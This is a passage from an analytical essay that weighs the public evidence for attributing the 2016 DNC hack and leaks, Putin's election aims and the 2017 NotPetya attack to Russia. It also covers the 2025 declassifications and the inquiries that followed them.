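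According to the indictment, the intruders reached the DNC through another party organisation, the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC). On 6 April 2016 they sent a DCCC employee a deceptive email, and she clicked on a link in it and entered her password. They used the password to get into the DCCC's network and installed X-Agent on at least ten computers. On 18 April X-Agent captured the login details of an employee who also had access to the DNC's network, and the intruders used these to enter that network. They eventually got into about 33 DNC computers.

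X-Agent sent what it collected to a server in Arizona that the GRU had leased. The officers called this server the "AMS panel" and used another computer overseas to hide the connection. On 22 April they compressed several gigabytes of DNC data, which they later moved through X-Tunnel to a leased computer in Illinois. Between about 25 May and 1 June they broke into the DNC's mail server and stole thousands of emails. During that week one officer, Ivan Yermakov, looked up commands for managing that type of server. On 31 May he also searched for what CrowdStrike had published about X-Agent and X-Tunnel.

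This was far better evidence for the first claim than CrowdStrike's inference from past targets, because prosecutors described the operation from the attackers' side, including searches by an officer named Yermakov. But they didn't explain how they had learned of the searches or how they knew he was at the keyboard. In the Sony complaint, Shields had shown how one email account led to another. The GRU indictment mostly gives the investigation's results without the steps, so outsiders cannot retrace how the government identified the officers.

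A trial was unlikely, as it was for the Chinese officers charged in 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*, presented the account as allegations.

Mueller's final report, which the U.S. Department of Justice released with redactions in 2019, repeated most of this account and added that the Arizona server had stored thousands of files of captured keystrokes, including passwords, banking information and internal messages. Prosecutors had alleged that the officers stole the DNC emails, but Mueller was slightly less definite, writing that they "appear to have stolen" them. Maté takes the change as a sign that the investigators did not really know. It does weaken the claim that the officers copied the emails, but Mueller stated without any such qualification that GRU officers had got into the mail server.

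### The servers that the FBI did not take

Critics of the first claim often start with how the DNC's computers were examined. Comey, the FBI's director, told Congress in March 2017 that the bureau never had direct access to the machines and relied on CrowdStrike's forensic work, though it would always prefer to examine the evidence itself. He had testified earlier that the FBI asked for access several times, but a DNC spokesperson said it never asked. The party also turned down help from DHS, according to Courthouse News' *DNC Spurned Help After Hack, Ex-Homeland Security Chief Says*.

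CrowdStrike replies that it never took the servers either. Investigators normally make an exact copy of each hard drive and of the computer's memory, whose contents are lost when the machine restarts. CrowdStrike says it gave the FBI such copies, along with other evidence, between June and December 2016, and Mueller confirmed that the bureau had received copies of DNC servers and traffic records.

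The FBI could look for malware without the original drives, because a complete copy contains the same data. But it had to trust CrowdStrike, which had made the copies and was being paid by the DNC. Maté thinks this made CrowdStrike a poor substitute for a neutral investigator. He points out that Shawn Henry, who led its team, had worked under Mueller at the FBI, and that in March 2017 the company had to retract a claim about Russian hacking of Ukrainian military equipment.

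Maté's best evidence comes from the prosecution of Roger Stone, a Trump adviser accused of lying to Congress. Stone's lawyers asked for CrowdStrike's full reports on the intrusion. Prosecutors answered that the government had only three drafts, which CrowdStrike had redacted before handing them over. The DNC's lawyers had assured the government that the missing passages concerned repairs and future defences, not who was responsible. That may well be true, but the government took the word of the victim's lawyers, and the public could not check it.

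The government also had evidence beyond the drafts. Investigators found DNC and DCCC employees' keystrokes on a leased server in Arizona, which would be hard to explain if CrowdStrike had invented the Russian intruders. Evidence of the Bitcoin payments, the phishing accounts and the searches by GRU officers also came from outside the DNC's machines. By 2018 the government's case no longer depended on CrowdStrike alone, although the public had to take prosecutors' word for much of this other evidence.

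### Did the files leave over the internet?

CrowdStrike had stronger evidence that intruders were in the DNC's network than that they had taken anything out of it. Henry explained this in private testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *Interview of Shawn Henry* (2017), which the committee released in 2020. In passages CrowdStrike quotes, he said the company had no sensor in place that recorded data leaving. It had "indicators" that somebody had removed data but no "concrete evidence", and it concluded from the circumstances that the data had left the network.

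Henry attributed the intrusion to the Russian government with a high degree of confidence, and his admission was only about the removal of the data. CrowdStrike says that investigators seldom see a theft as it happens, because victims usually call them in afterwards. Sceptics treated the testimony as a collapse of the whole case. The Libertarian Institute's *Twin Pillars of Russiagate Crumble* (2020) described it as an admission that the FBI had no concrete evidence that Russia had hacked the DNC to take the emails, but Henry was speaking for CrowdStrike, not the FBI.

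That explanation does not fully fit this case. CrowdStrike started work on 1 May, and prosecutors date the theft from the mail server to between 25 May and 1 June. The company says it spent those weeks locating the intruders so that it could remove them all at once. It began removing them on 10 June. This is a reasonable way to clean up a network, but it means that the most important theft probably took place while CrowdStrike was there, and that the company had no direct record of it. Mueller's phrase "appear to have stolen" is consistent with the lack of a direct record.

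Other evidence partly fills this gap. WikiLeaks published the emails, so somebody certainly obtained them. The latest one in the collection was dated 25 May, about when the GRU allegedly entered the mail server. This timing fits the prosecutors' account but does not prove who took the emails, because an insider could have copied them on the same day.

Veteran Intelligence Professionals for Sanity (VIPS), a group of former US intelligence officers, argued that an insider had done just that. Their argument relied on the files' timestamps. A computer usually records when it last wrote each file, so anyone with a batch of copied files can work out how long the copying took and divide the files' total size by that time to get the speed. VIPS thought the speed in the DNC case was too high for a transfer over the internet, and inferred that somebody had copied the files directly onto a portable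 drive.

William Binney, a former NSA technical director and a member of the group, made a similar argument in a sworn statement for Stone's defence. Prosecutors replied that Russian officers could have hacked the files and then passed them among themselves on a thumb drive. The timestamps would look the same, because they may record a later copy rather than the first. Binney could not rule this out when Maté interviewed him.

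Maté argues that if neither side can rule out the other's account, an inside job remains possible. The copying speed does leave it possible, but it fits both explanations equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The insider theory has little other support, while the GRU theory has the evidence of the intrusion.

Binney also argued that the NSA could have established when the data left and what route it took. He doubted that the indictment drew on NSA intelligence because the dates it gave were approximate. The NSA declined to say whether it had contributed. An agency might keep precise times secret to protect its methods, so such records could exist even though the indictment omits them, but the government's supporters cannot cite records they have not seen as evidence.

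### From the GRU to WikiLeaks

To support the second claim, prosecutors had to show that the GRU ran the online personas used to release the documents. Their most striking evidence about Guccifer 2.0 came from a Moscow server that Unit 74455 used and managed. Between 4:19 and 4:56 p.m. on 15 June 2016, somebody logged in to the server and searched for phrases including "some hundred sheets", "think twice about" and "company's competence". At 7:02 p.m. that day, Guccifer 2.0 published its first post, which contained all three phrases.

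The match is hard to explain as coincidence, partly because the English is so odd. Anyone can read the post, but only the government has shown any sign of having the search records. It did not say whether it got them by watching the server, from a search company or in some other way. If the records are genuine, the writer of the post was almost certainly working for the GRU or sharing its computer.

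The evidence about DCLeaks was mainly financial. The online account that funded its web address had also paid for a server. The email address used to register that server had also been used to open the link-shortening account used in the phishing email to Podesta. The same pool of bitcoin also paid for a server that hosted DCLeaks and for a VPN account from which somebody later logged in to Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account. When Guccifer 2.0 offered a reporter stolen emails in late June, the reporter received a password to a hidden part of the DCLeaks website. This suggests that one group, or two working closely together, controlled both names and had taken part in the hacking.

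Outsiders can check a little of the money trail because Bitcoin payments are recorded on a public ledger. For example, the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia described a request, made around 1 February 2016, to send exactly 0.026043 bitcoin, and anyone can search the ledger for a payment of that amount. But the ledger lists strings of characters instead of names, so outsiders can't use it to confirm that GRU officers controlled the email account that received the request.

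Prosecutors quoted messages between Guccifer 2.0 and WikiLeaks, which they called "Organization 1". On 22 June, WikiLeaks asked for any new DNC material. On 6 July, it asked for anything about Clinton within days because the convention was approaching. After some failed attempts, Guccifer 2.0 sent an encrypted file on 14 July with instructions for opening an online archive. On 18 July, WikiLeaks confirmed that it had "the 1Gb or so archive" and would release the documents that week. It published the DNC emails four days later.

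Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, denied that his source was the Russian government or any other government, and said he had not published anything from Guccifer 2.0. If the messages are authentic, the second denial is very hard to believe. Assange had also hinted that Seth Rich, a DNC employee killed in July 2016, might have been a source. Mueller called the implication false and wrote that the records of file transfers discredited WikiLeaks' claims about where its material came from.

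Maté asks how Assange could have announced emails about Clinton before he had spoken to their source. Assange said on television on 12 June that he had the emails and that they were awaiting publication. But Mueller dated WikiLeaks' first known contact with DCLeaks to 14 June and with Guccifer 2.0 to 22 June, and the archive changed hands in July.

Assange may have meant something else. WikiLeaks had published about 30,000 of Clinton's emails in March, after their release under freedom of information law, and more could have been on the way. In its message of 14 June, DCLeaks mentioned Assange's announcement and said that it had sensitive information "too", as though it had not supplied the material he meant. Investigators could also have missed an earlier contact. Mueller did not settle the question or interview Assange, who had offered to discuss evidence about his sources. That was a missed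 chance to test the account, though Assange had an obvious interest in protecting whoever had supplied the files.

Mueller's evidence was also incomplete about how the files reached WikiLeaks. The GRU and WikiLeaks had both tried to hide their communications, and he could not rule out that visitors had carried some of the documents to Assange. He had no equivalent of the July exchange for the Podesta emails, so he relied on an encrypted file that DCLeaks sent to WikiLeaks on 22 September, a string of characters that looked like a password, and dates attached to the emails that suggested somebody had prepared them for transfer on 19 September. The U.S. Department of Justice also withheld part of his explanation. Mueller begins one sentence by stating that the GRU clearly transferred the DNC and Podesta documents to WikiLeaks, and the department blacked out the rest.

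The evidence that the GRU gave WikiLeaks the DNC emails is strong if the messages and search records are what prosecutors say they are. There is good evidence of who stole the Podesta emails, but the evidence of how they reached WikiLeaks is weaker.

### Did Putin want to help Trump?

The main public document for the third claim is still the January 2017 assessment. The CIA, FBI and NSA all had high confidence that Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election, that it was meant to damage Clinton's chances, and that he had developed a clear preference for Trump. The CIA and FBI also had high confidence that he and his government had "aspired to help" Trump's chances by discrediting Clinton, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

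The NSA accepted the conclusion and disagreed only about how well the sources supported it. That disagreement is a little puzzling, since harming one candidate in what was effectively a two-way race generally helps the other. The public version did not explain why the NSA was less sure, so readers could not tell whether the agency distrusted a particular source or was more cautious about motives.

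The reasons the agencies published came mostly from public behaviour. Putin had blamed Clinton for encouraging protests against him in 2011 and 2012. He had praised Trump's policy of working with Russia, and had worked well with Western leaders whose business interests made them friendlier to Moscow. Russian state media had covered Clinton harshly and Trump more favourably. ODNI acknowledged that some judgments about the Kremlin's intentions rested on what loyal politicians, state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts said. The annex on the Russian television channel RT was longer than the main text and dated from 2012, when Trump was not a candidate.

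The leaks also hurt Democrats more than Republicans. The agencies wrote that Russia had collected information on Republican targets but had not published it in a comparable way. Mueller later identified about 300 emails from Republicans on DCLeaks, compared with the tens of thousands from Democrats. He also reported that on 27 July 2016, about five hours after Trump publicly said he hoped Russia would find Clinton's missing emails, GRU officers tried for the first time to break into accounts at her personal office. The timing suggests that they may have been responding to him, but it does not show what Putin had told them to achieve. The GRU indictment also reveals little about that goal, because it accuses the officers of interfering with the election without alleging that they did so to elect Trump.

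Russian officers trying to weaken an expected President Clinton would have stolen and published many of the same emails as officers trying to elect Trump. The agencies believed that the Russian campaign concentrated on weakening her future presidency when she seemed likely to win. To tell the two motives apart, the public would need evidence of what Putin had said or ordered in private, and in January 2017 the agencies withheld whatever evidence of that kind they had.

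## What happened when the secret file on 2016 was reopened?

Most of the secret evidence released since then concerns the third claim, that Putin wanted to help Trump. In 2020, senators from both parties published their judgment of the 2017 assessment after reading the classified material behind it. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, his officials declassified documents that criticised the assessment, and prosecutors began investigating whether the people responsible for it had committed crimes.

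### What the senators could see

The Senate Intelligence Committee oversees the spy agencies, and its members can read secret material. They had access to the classified version of the assessment and the intelligence behind it, and they interviewed officials who had written the assessment. They could therefore check whether an intelligence report supported the sentence that relied on it.

The committee published its review in April 2020, with much of the text blacked out. The committee found the agencies' case coherent and saw no reason to dispute their conclusions, including the one that Putin preferred Trump. The analysts consistently told the committee that they had faced no political pressure. Senators thought the NSA's lower confidence in one judgment reflected a reasonable disagreement, which the agencies had debated openly.

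The committee also looked at the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports about Trump and Russia by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. Clinton's campaign and the DNC had paid for his research. The FBI wanted the dossier in the assessment, CIA analysts objected, and the agencies settled on a summary in an annex to the most highly classified version. The committee found that the analysts had not relied on the dossier for any of their judgments. The public version released in January 2017 did not mention the annex.

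The committee, which Republicans controlled throughout, endorsed a finding that a Republican president had repeatedly attacked. That makes its verdict more credible than the agencies' defence of their own work. But the redactions hid much of the discussion of sources, so the public had to trust the senators' reading of evidence it still couldn't see.

### One phrase about Putin's hopes

John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, ordered an internal review of the assessment in May 2025 and published the review in July. The reviewers criticised how the agencies had produced the assessment. The main authors had less than a week to write a draft, many analysts could not see the most sensitive intelligence, and the heads of the agencies were unusually involved.

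The reviewers were most critical of the judgment that Putin "aspired to help" Trump. They disclosed that two senior CIA managers responsible for Russia had asked Brennan, then the agency's director, to remove it, but he kept it in. The managers thought that it was weakly supported and that the assessment's other, stronger findings about Russia's intentions made it unnecessary.

The review also gave the NSA's reasons for having only moderate confidence in this judgment, which the public version had left out. NSA officials worried that the judgment had few sources and little corroboration, and that the evidence could be read another way. The NSA's director, Michael Rogers, had hinted at this in May 2017, when he told senators that the judgment had fewer sources than the others.

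Even so, the CIA's reviewers considered the assessment as a whole defensible and accepted that the main intelligence report behind the judgment was credible. They did not conclude that the judgment was false, or challenge the claims that the GRU had broken into the DNC and leaked its files. Ratcliffe went much further when he announced the review, accusing Brennan, Comey and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence under Obama, of manipulating intelligence to hurt Trump.

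Three weeks later, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, released a report that Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee had completed in 2020. It quoted some of the secret evidence. According to a CIA source, Putin had decided to leak the DNC emails after coming to believe that Clinton was likely to win and that Trump, "whose victory Putin was counting on", would probably not win convincingly.

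The House staff wrote that this phrase was the only classified evidence cited for the claim that Putin aspired to help Trump. It was unclear how the source had obtained the information, and a senior CIA officer had told the staff that five people read the phrase five ways. "Counting on" could mean that Putin wanted Trump to win, expected him to win, or had plans that depended on it. The staff also argued that Russia had held back damaging material about Clinton, which would be odd if Putin had badly wanted her to lose.

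The argument about the phrase is stronger than the one about the unused material. Russia might have held that material back because it was unreliable, or because Russia expected to need it against a future President Clinton. The phrase does suggest that Putin hoped for a Trump victory, but one ambiguous remark from one source is a weak basis for high confidence. The NSA's moderate confidence fits the released evidence better. The House staff still considered most of the assessment's other findings sound, so their report does little to support the idea that the agencies invented Russian interference.

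Brennan and Clapper replied in the New York Times that later inquiries, including the Senate's, had confirmed the main findings. They also said the dossier had not been a source for the assessment's conclusions. Democrats objected that one party's staff had written the House report, and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said its release put intelligence sources at risk.

The dispute over the dossier is partly about what counts as using a source. The CIA's reviewers and the House staff both pointed out that, in the most classified version of the assessment, a list of points supporting the "aspired" judgment referred readers to the annex. Even if the analysts reached their conclusion without the dossier, as the Senate committee found, the reference gave readers the impression that the dossier was supporting evidence. The CIA's head of analysis had warned Brennan that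 including the dossier in any form would damage the credibility of the whole paper. Brennan replied that he thought the information warranted inclusion.

### What the FBI and NSA thought in September 2016

Gabbard had released another set of documents on 18 July 2025 and accused officials in the Obama administration of a "treasonous conspiracy" against Trump. She pointed to a December 2016 draft of the president's daily intelligence briefing, which concluded that Russian and criminal hackers did not affect the election result through cyberattacks on election infrastructure. Officials withdrew the draft before it reached Obama, who then ordered the full review that led to the 2017 assessment. Gabbard argued that they had suppressed a finding they disliked and replaced it with its opposite.

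But the draft was about attacks on systems such as voter databases and voting machines, while the DNC case was about stolen emails. Russia could have leaked the emails without attacking a voting machine. The 2017 assessment reported that the systems Russian hackers had targeted were not involved in counting votes. The draft therefore doesn't contradict any of the three claims. Obama's spokesman similarly said that nothing in the documents undercut the conclusion that Russia had tried to influence the election but had not successfully changed votes.

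Another document in the release, an intelligence assessment dated 12 September 2016, matters more to the second claim. In it, the FBI and NSA reported low confidence in attributing the leaks to Russia. Their doubt was about who had published the files, not who had broken into the DNC. They agreed that the disclosures looked like something Russia might do, but they lacked the technical details to connect the material posted online with Russian state hackers.

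The low confidence helps explain why DHS and ODNI were more cautious about the leaks than about the thefts in their public accusation that October. On this point, the statement seems to have fairly reflected the private doubts.

By January 2017, the agencies had high confidence that the GRU was behind the leaks. They could have collected better evidence over the previous four months, during which WikiLeaks published the Podesta emails. Analysts may also have become more certain because senior officials wanted a firm answer. Gabbard's documents show that the agencies changed their position, but do not include enough of the later intelligence to show whether the change was justified at the time.

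The case for the second claim, that the GRU leaked the emails, no longer depends on what the agencies knew that January. Mueller's prosecutors later described Guccifer 2.0's searches on a GRU server and its messages to WikiLeaks, the kind of technical link the FBI and NSA had said was missing. But prosecutors did not say when the government had obtained this evidence. The claim may well be true even if the agencies became highly confident in it too early.

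### A Russian file about Clinton

The last major release that July, which dealt with a different accusation, was a previously classified annex to John Durham's 2023 report. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, published it on the 31st. Durham, a special counsel appointed during Trump's first term, had investigated how the FBI came to examine links between Trump's campaign and Russia.

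The annex discussed emails that US intelligence had obtained from Russian spies. In them, an official at the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation founded by George Soros, appeared to describe a plan by Clinton's campaign to link Trump with Putin and the hacking. Durham criticised the FBI for not looking properly into this intelligence while it was investigating Trump's campaign. Grassley and Kash Patel, the FBI's director, presented the annex as evidence that Clinton's campaign had plotted to frame Trump.

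The emails' supposed author told investigators that, as far as he could remember, he had not written them. Durham's best assessment was that Russian spies had assembled them from several messages stolen from American organisations. Clinton had told Durham's team that the alleged plan looked like Russian disinformation to her.

Clinton's campaign tried to draw attention to Trump's links with Russia, so parts of the story may be true even if the emails are not authentic. But the annex contains little about whether the GRU broke into the DNC, whether it leaked the files or what Putin wanted.

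Ratcliffe had released part of this story in September 2020, when he was director of national intelligence and Trump was running for re-election. He told senators that Russian intelligence had alleged such a plan, but acknowledged that US agencies did not know whether the allegation was accurate, exaggerated or fabricated. The fuller release in 2025 gave the public more reason to doubt the emails, although the officials promoting it said it supported the story.

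### The search for a crime

Prosecutors have investigated Brennan along two lines. In Washington, they are examining whether he lied to Congress in 2023 when he testified that the CIA had opposed including the Steele dossier in the assessment. His message to the head of analysis is awkward for him because it shows that he supported including the information. But his testimony was that the CIA was opposed, and many of its analysts were. Brennan denies lying. Prosecutors issued subpoenas in this investigation in the spring of 2026, then withdrew them in favour of voluntary interviews, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026).

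Prosecutors in Florida have pursued a much broader theory, known as the "grand conspiracy", that officials who investigated Trump over about a decade conspired to deprive him of his civil rights. The inquiry covers the Russia investigation and the FBI's 2022 search for classified documents at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate.

The five-year time limit for prosecution is one reason to join these events together, because the work on the assessment is too old to charge by itself. Harry Litman, a former US attorney and harsh critic of the case, argues in *The Grand Conspiracy's Grand Collapse* (2026) that this is why prosecutors have stretched the supposed conspiracy to include the Mar-a-Lago search and Brennan's 2023 testimony. For the theory to hold, prosecutors would need to show that the later events were part of the same criminal agreement, not just that some of the same people had investigated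 Trump more than once.

Several prosecutors have left the inquiry. In April 2026, the Justice Department removed Maria Medetis Long, a career national security prosecutor, after she raised concerns about the Brennan investigation, according to the Associated Press' *Trump's 'grand conspiracy' probe presses on with subpoenas*. Days later, the department swore in Joseph diGenova, a former US attorney who had promoted the theory of a "deep state" conspiracy against Trump. DiGenova left on 10 September without charging anyone.

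DiGenova said in the New York Post that anyone who wanted indictments without evidence had "an ethical problem". But he then told the Associated Press that the newspaper had taken his words out of context, that there was "plenty of evidence" and that some people wanted results too quickly. His departure therefore doesn't show whether the case was weak or just slow. Medetis Long's removal is better evidence of doubts inside the team, because she had raised them before she was removed.

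On the day diGenova left, prosecutors gave Brennan's lawyer a subpoena requiring Brennan to testify before a grand jury in Fort Pierce, Florida, on 15 October. They also said he was still a target of the false-statement investigation in Washington.

On 6 November, Jason Reding Quiñones, the US attorney who oversaw the Florida inquiry, also resigned. The Associated Press, in *2 Justice Department officials resign* (2026), cited people familiar with the matter who said that officials in Washington had been frustrated with his management and that investigators had recently postponed several witnesses' grand jury testimony. On 19 November, it became public that the department had assigned Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor from Los Angeles, to investigate the Mar-a-Lago search. Deese (2026), in *DOJ taps Los Angeles federal prosecutor to investigate Mar-a-Lago raid*, took this as a sign that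 the inquiry was still active, while Litman thought that handing over part of the inquiry might mean the larger case was collapsing.

As of 20 November 2026, prosecutors had brought no charge establishing the supposed conspiracy, and there was no public indictment of Brennan. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, had pleaded guilty in a separate case to mishandling classified information.

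The Justice Department's inspector general and its prosecutors had already looked for crimes behind the Russia inquiry. They found errors by FBI agents, but no criminal wrongdoing by senior law enforcement officials and no proof of a conspiracy against Trump. Analysts can be hasty or overconfident without committing a crime, so these findings don't show that the assessment was well made.

### Correction or manipulation?

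A US president can declassify almost any intelligence document, and officials such as the director of national intelligence also have broad powers to declassify. They can publish the parts of a file that help them and keep the rest secret. When another party wins an election, it gains control of the same file and can publish different parts.

Defenders of the 2025 releases can argue that the public finally learned about real mistakes through them. In January 2017, the outgoing administration published the conclusion that Putin had aspired to help Trump, but did not mention that senior CIA managers wanted to remove that conclusion, or that a reference to the dossier appeared beside the supporting evidence. Officials whose reputations depended on the assessment had little reason to publish these facts. Readers can now better understand why the NSA was less confident, and can judge the phrase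 about Putin's hopes for themselves.

Critics can point out that Trump's officials repeatedly claimed more than their documents supported. Ratcliffe turned a review that criticised procedures and one judgment into an accusation of deliberate manipulation. Gabbard used a finding about election infrastructure to attack a conclusion about emails. She also released a report by one party's staff almost in full but left the redactions in the bipartisan Senate review, which had reached a different conclusion about Putin's preference. The timing was suspicious too, since the Associated Press reported that officials announced the new investigation while trying to change the subject from their handling of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

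The documents corrected the public record in some important ways, but the officials who released them described them misleadingly. The CIA review would leave a reader less sure that Putin had aspired to help Trump, but someone who heard only Ratcliffe's description might doubt that Russia had interfered at all.

Former officials are also at a disadvantage. If Brennan knows of a classified report that would support him, he can't legally publish it. He also can't be sure that the government will keep records he might need. In July 2026 he sued to make the Justice Department preserve its files on the investigations, and his lawyers argued that prosecutors had "vindictively singled out" their client, according to CBS News' *Former CIA Director John Brennan sues Justice Dept., Trump officials*. His lawyers also accused the department of recently erasing or failing to keep records. In October,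 Judge Jia Cobb found Brennan's arguments too speculative and so declined to order the department to preserve everything (Tucker, 2026, *Justice Department doesn't have to save records from inquiries*).

The releases also make it harder to know when secrecy is necessary. In 2017, the agencies said they had to leave out the supporting intelligence to protect their sources. Eight years later, Gabbard published a description of some of that intelligence, and the Washington Post reported that she had overridden CIA officials who wanted to hide more of it. Outsiders can't tell whether the source no longer needed as much protection or she accepted a risk that the CIA did not want to take.

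## Why was the attribution of NotPetya accepted with so little published proof?

Governments published less evidence about NotPetya than about the Sony or DNC intrusions, but their claim that the Russian military was responsible met much less resistance. The attack began on 27 June 2017, when computers across Ukraine started displaying a message demanding $300 in bitcoin to unlock their files.

NotPetya arrived through M.E.Doc, accounting software used by about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses. Cisco, an American network company, sent investigators to the software's maker. *The MeDoc Connection*, by Cisco's research team Talos, reports that an intruder had stolen an administrator's login details and hidden a backdoor (a secret way in) in M.E.Doc updates released in April, May and June. On the day of the attack, the intruder redirected the company's update server to another machine for about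 three hours and twenty minutes. Cisco's researchers saw no new organisations infected outside that period.

Once inside an organisation, NotPetya spread from computer to computer on its own. It used stolen passwords and a leaked hacking tool that, according to TechTarget's *CIA attributes NotPetya attacks to Russian spy agency*, the NSA had developed. In *TeleBots are back* (2017), the Slovak security company ESET found that the foreign victims had network connections to branches or business partners in Ukraine. ESET thought the attackers had underestimated how far the program would spread.

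Ukrainian police counted more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine, and The Independent reported that the attack reached 64 other countries. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) put the Danish shipping company Maersk's losses at $300 million. The disruption affected 76 of Maersk's ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. In a 2018 briefing published by The American Presidency Project, US officials said that several American hospitals could not create electronic records for more than a week.

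Nobody has published a full count of the losses. RNZ's *GCSB condemns major cyber attack* (February 2018) estimated that companies lost more than $1.2 billion, which looks far too low, since the American drug maker Merck alone later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. The most widely quoted figure, $10 billion, comes from a White House estimate that Tom Bossert, Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The White House did not publish its calculations.

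### Ransomware that could not collect a ransom

Analysts soon decided that the ransom demand was a disguise. ESET found that the attackers could not have supplied a working key for a locked disk, and that a victim could not have typed one in anyway. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later added, in a release WiredGov republished as *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), that the ransom note gave the attackers no way to tell whose data to unlock. Victims were all told to pay into the same bitcoin wallet, and the email provider quickly closed the account the attackers needed to confirm payments.

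Careless criminals might also have written a program that couldn't restore files. ESET described some of the flaws as mistakes, although its *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* (2017) concluded that the attackers had meant to cause damage.

Cisco Talos had a better argument. The intruder could run any program on the computers of most Ukrainian businesses and had been able to collect information from them. A thief or a spy could have exploited that access for years. The attack exposed the backdoor and ended the access, while its ransom scheme could earn very little. Cisco's researchers therefore had high confidence that the attack was destructive and not motivated by money. This made an ordinary criminal gang a less likely culprit, but it was not evidence that any particular state was responsible.

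### From a group of hackers to a government

On 30 June, three days after the attack, ESET published its first evidence linking NotPetya to a group it called TeleBots. The group had attacked Ukrainian banks and other organisations in December 2016 and had links to the hackers behind a 2015 power cut in Ukraine. NotPetya looked for nearly the same types of file as a wiping program that TeleBots had used. There were also signs that a backdoor belonging to the group had reached victims through M.E.Doc's updates. ESET published file hashes and server addresses, so other researchers could check much of this.

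On 1 July, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, blamed the Russian state. Fortune's *Ukraine Blames Russian Security Services for Recent Cyber Attack* (2017) reports the SBU's claim that its data, some of it from antivirus companies, linked the attack to the groups behind the attacks of December 2016, and that this showed Russia's special services were involved. The conclusion follows only if Russia ran those groups, which the SBU assumed. Rogers had criticised the FBI for a similar assumption in the Sony case. The SBU also said it had seized equipment Russian agents had used for cyberattacks that May and June, but outsiders could not examine it.

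Other companies were more cautious. Moscow-based Kaspersky compared NotPetya with older wiping programs from BlackEnergy, the group associated with the 2015 power cut. Its *A gut feeling of old acquaintances, new tools, and a common battleground* reported that the programs targeted similar lists of file types but used quite different code to search through files. Kaspersky's researchers combined several shared features into a search rule that matched only NotPetya and BlackEnergy programs in their large collection. They still called the link a "low confidence but persistent hunch" and asked other researchers to confirm or disprove it.

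One of the SBU's claims, that the same hackers had attacked the power grid in December 2016, went beyond the public evidence at the time. According to ESET's *New TeleBots backdoor* (2018), nobody had published concrete evidence linking TeleBots to the malware used in that blackout. ESET found some in April 2018, when TeleBots tried to install a program that appeared to be an improved version of the blackout malware's main backdoor. The SBU therefore seems to have been right, but the public had no evidence it could check until October 2018.

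None of these companies' reports blamed a government. ESET says it does not speculate about which state is responsible for an attack, because it takes no part in police or intelligence investigations on the ground.

### The statements of February 2018

For more than six months, Western governments said little in public about who was behind NotPetya. In January 2018 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded in November, with "high confidence", that the GRU had created it. The story, relayed in UNIAN's *Russian military was behind NotPetya cyberattack in Ukraine, CIA concludes*, relied on unnamed officials describing classified reports. The officials said the hackers worked for the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technology, also known as Unit 74455, one of the two GRU units in the DNC case. The CIA declined to comment.

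Britain made its accusation on 15 February. The UK Government's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* reported the NCSC's assessment that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". Ministers went further and blamed "the Kremlin", citing the NCSC's high confidence and "the broader context", which they did not explain. The NCSC's own release described how NotPetya worked, but its only evidence of who was responsible was "several indicators" of "a high level of planning, research and technical capability", which is not unique to Russian attackers.

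The American accusation came a few hours later and was even shorter, at four sentences. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* calls NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", blames the Russian military and promises "international consequences". It gives no evidence or confidence level.

Insurance Journal (2018) reported that many private experts had already published the same conclusion, so readers could look in their work for evidence that the governments had left out. But that work mostly connected one set of hackers with another, and the claim that the hackers worked for the Russian military still depended on secret intelligence.

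Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the attack had hit Russian companies too. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the accusations "unsubstantiated and groundless" and part of a "Russophobic campaign". He was right that the governments had not substantiated them. The Russian infections had also led some researchers to doubt Russia's role in the first days after the attack, when the oil company Rosneft was among the first to report an infection. But these infections are weak evidence either way, because NotPetya spread automatically through connected networks and could easily have damaged companies in the attacker's own country if the attacker lost control of it.

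### Did the allies check for themselves?

By the next day, all five members of the Five Eyes, an alliance whose members share intelligence, had made statements. They differed in what they claimed and in how they said they knew:

- Britain relied on an assessment by the NCSC, its own agency.
- The United States did not give a basis for its claim, though the press reports suggest that the CIA had investigated.
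- Australia blamed "Russian state sponsored actors". The Australian Government (2018) said it had acted on advice from its own intelligence agencies and consulted the United States and Britain.
- Canada's electronic spying agency, CSE (2018), said that it "also assesses" that "actors in Russia" had developed NotPetya. It did not blame the Russian government or say who had launched the attack.
- New Zealand did not claim to have reached its own judgment. In GCSB's *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*, the country's electronic spying agency said that its partners had made the attribution and that it supported them. The agency's head, Andrew Hampton, said the partners had "credible intelligence".

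The Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya* (2017), an entry in a database of cyber operations, also lists statements from Estonia, Denmark and Lithuania. Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, counted eleven countries that had joined Britain in the attribution.

A joint attribution of this kind can partly replace published proof. People who distrust the American government may be more willing to believe an accusation that several other governments have also made. *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* interprets the NotPetya statements as an attempt by governments to lend each other credibility without revealing sources, because they knew the public might not trust them. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, a speech given that May, Wright (2018) argued that an assessment becomes more certain when more states take part in the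 attribution. He also said that international law does not require a state to disclose the information behind an accusation.

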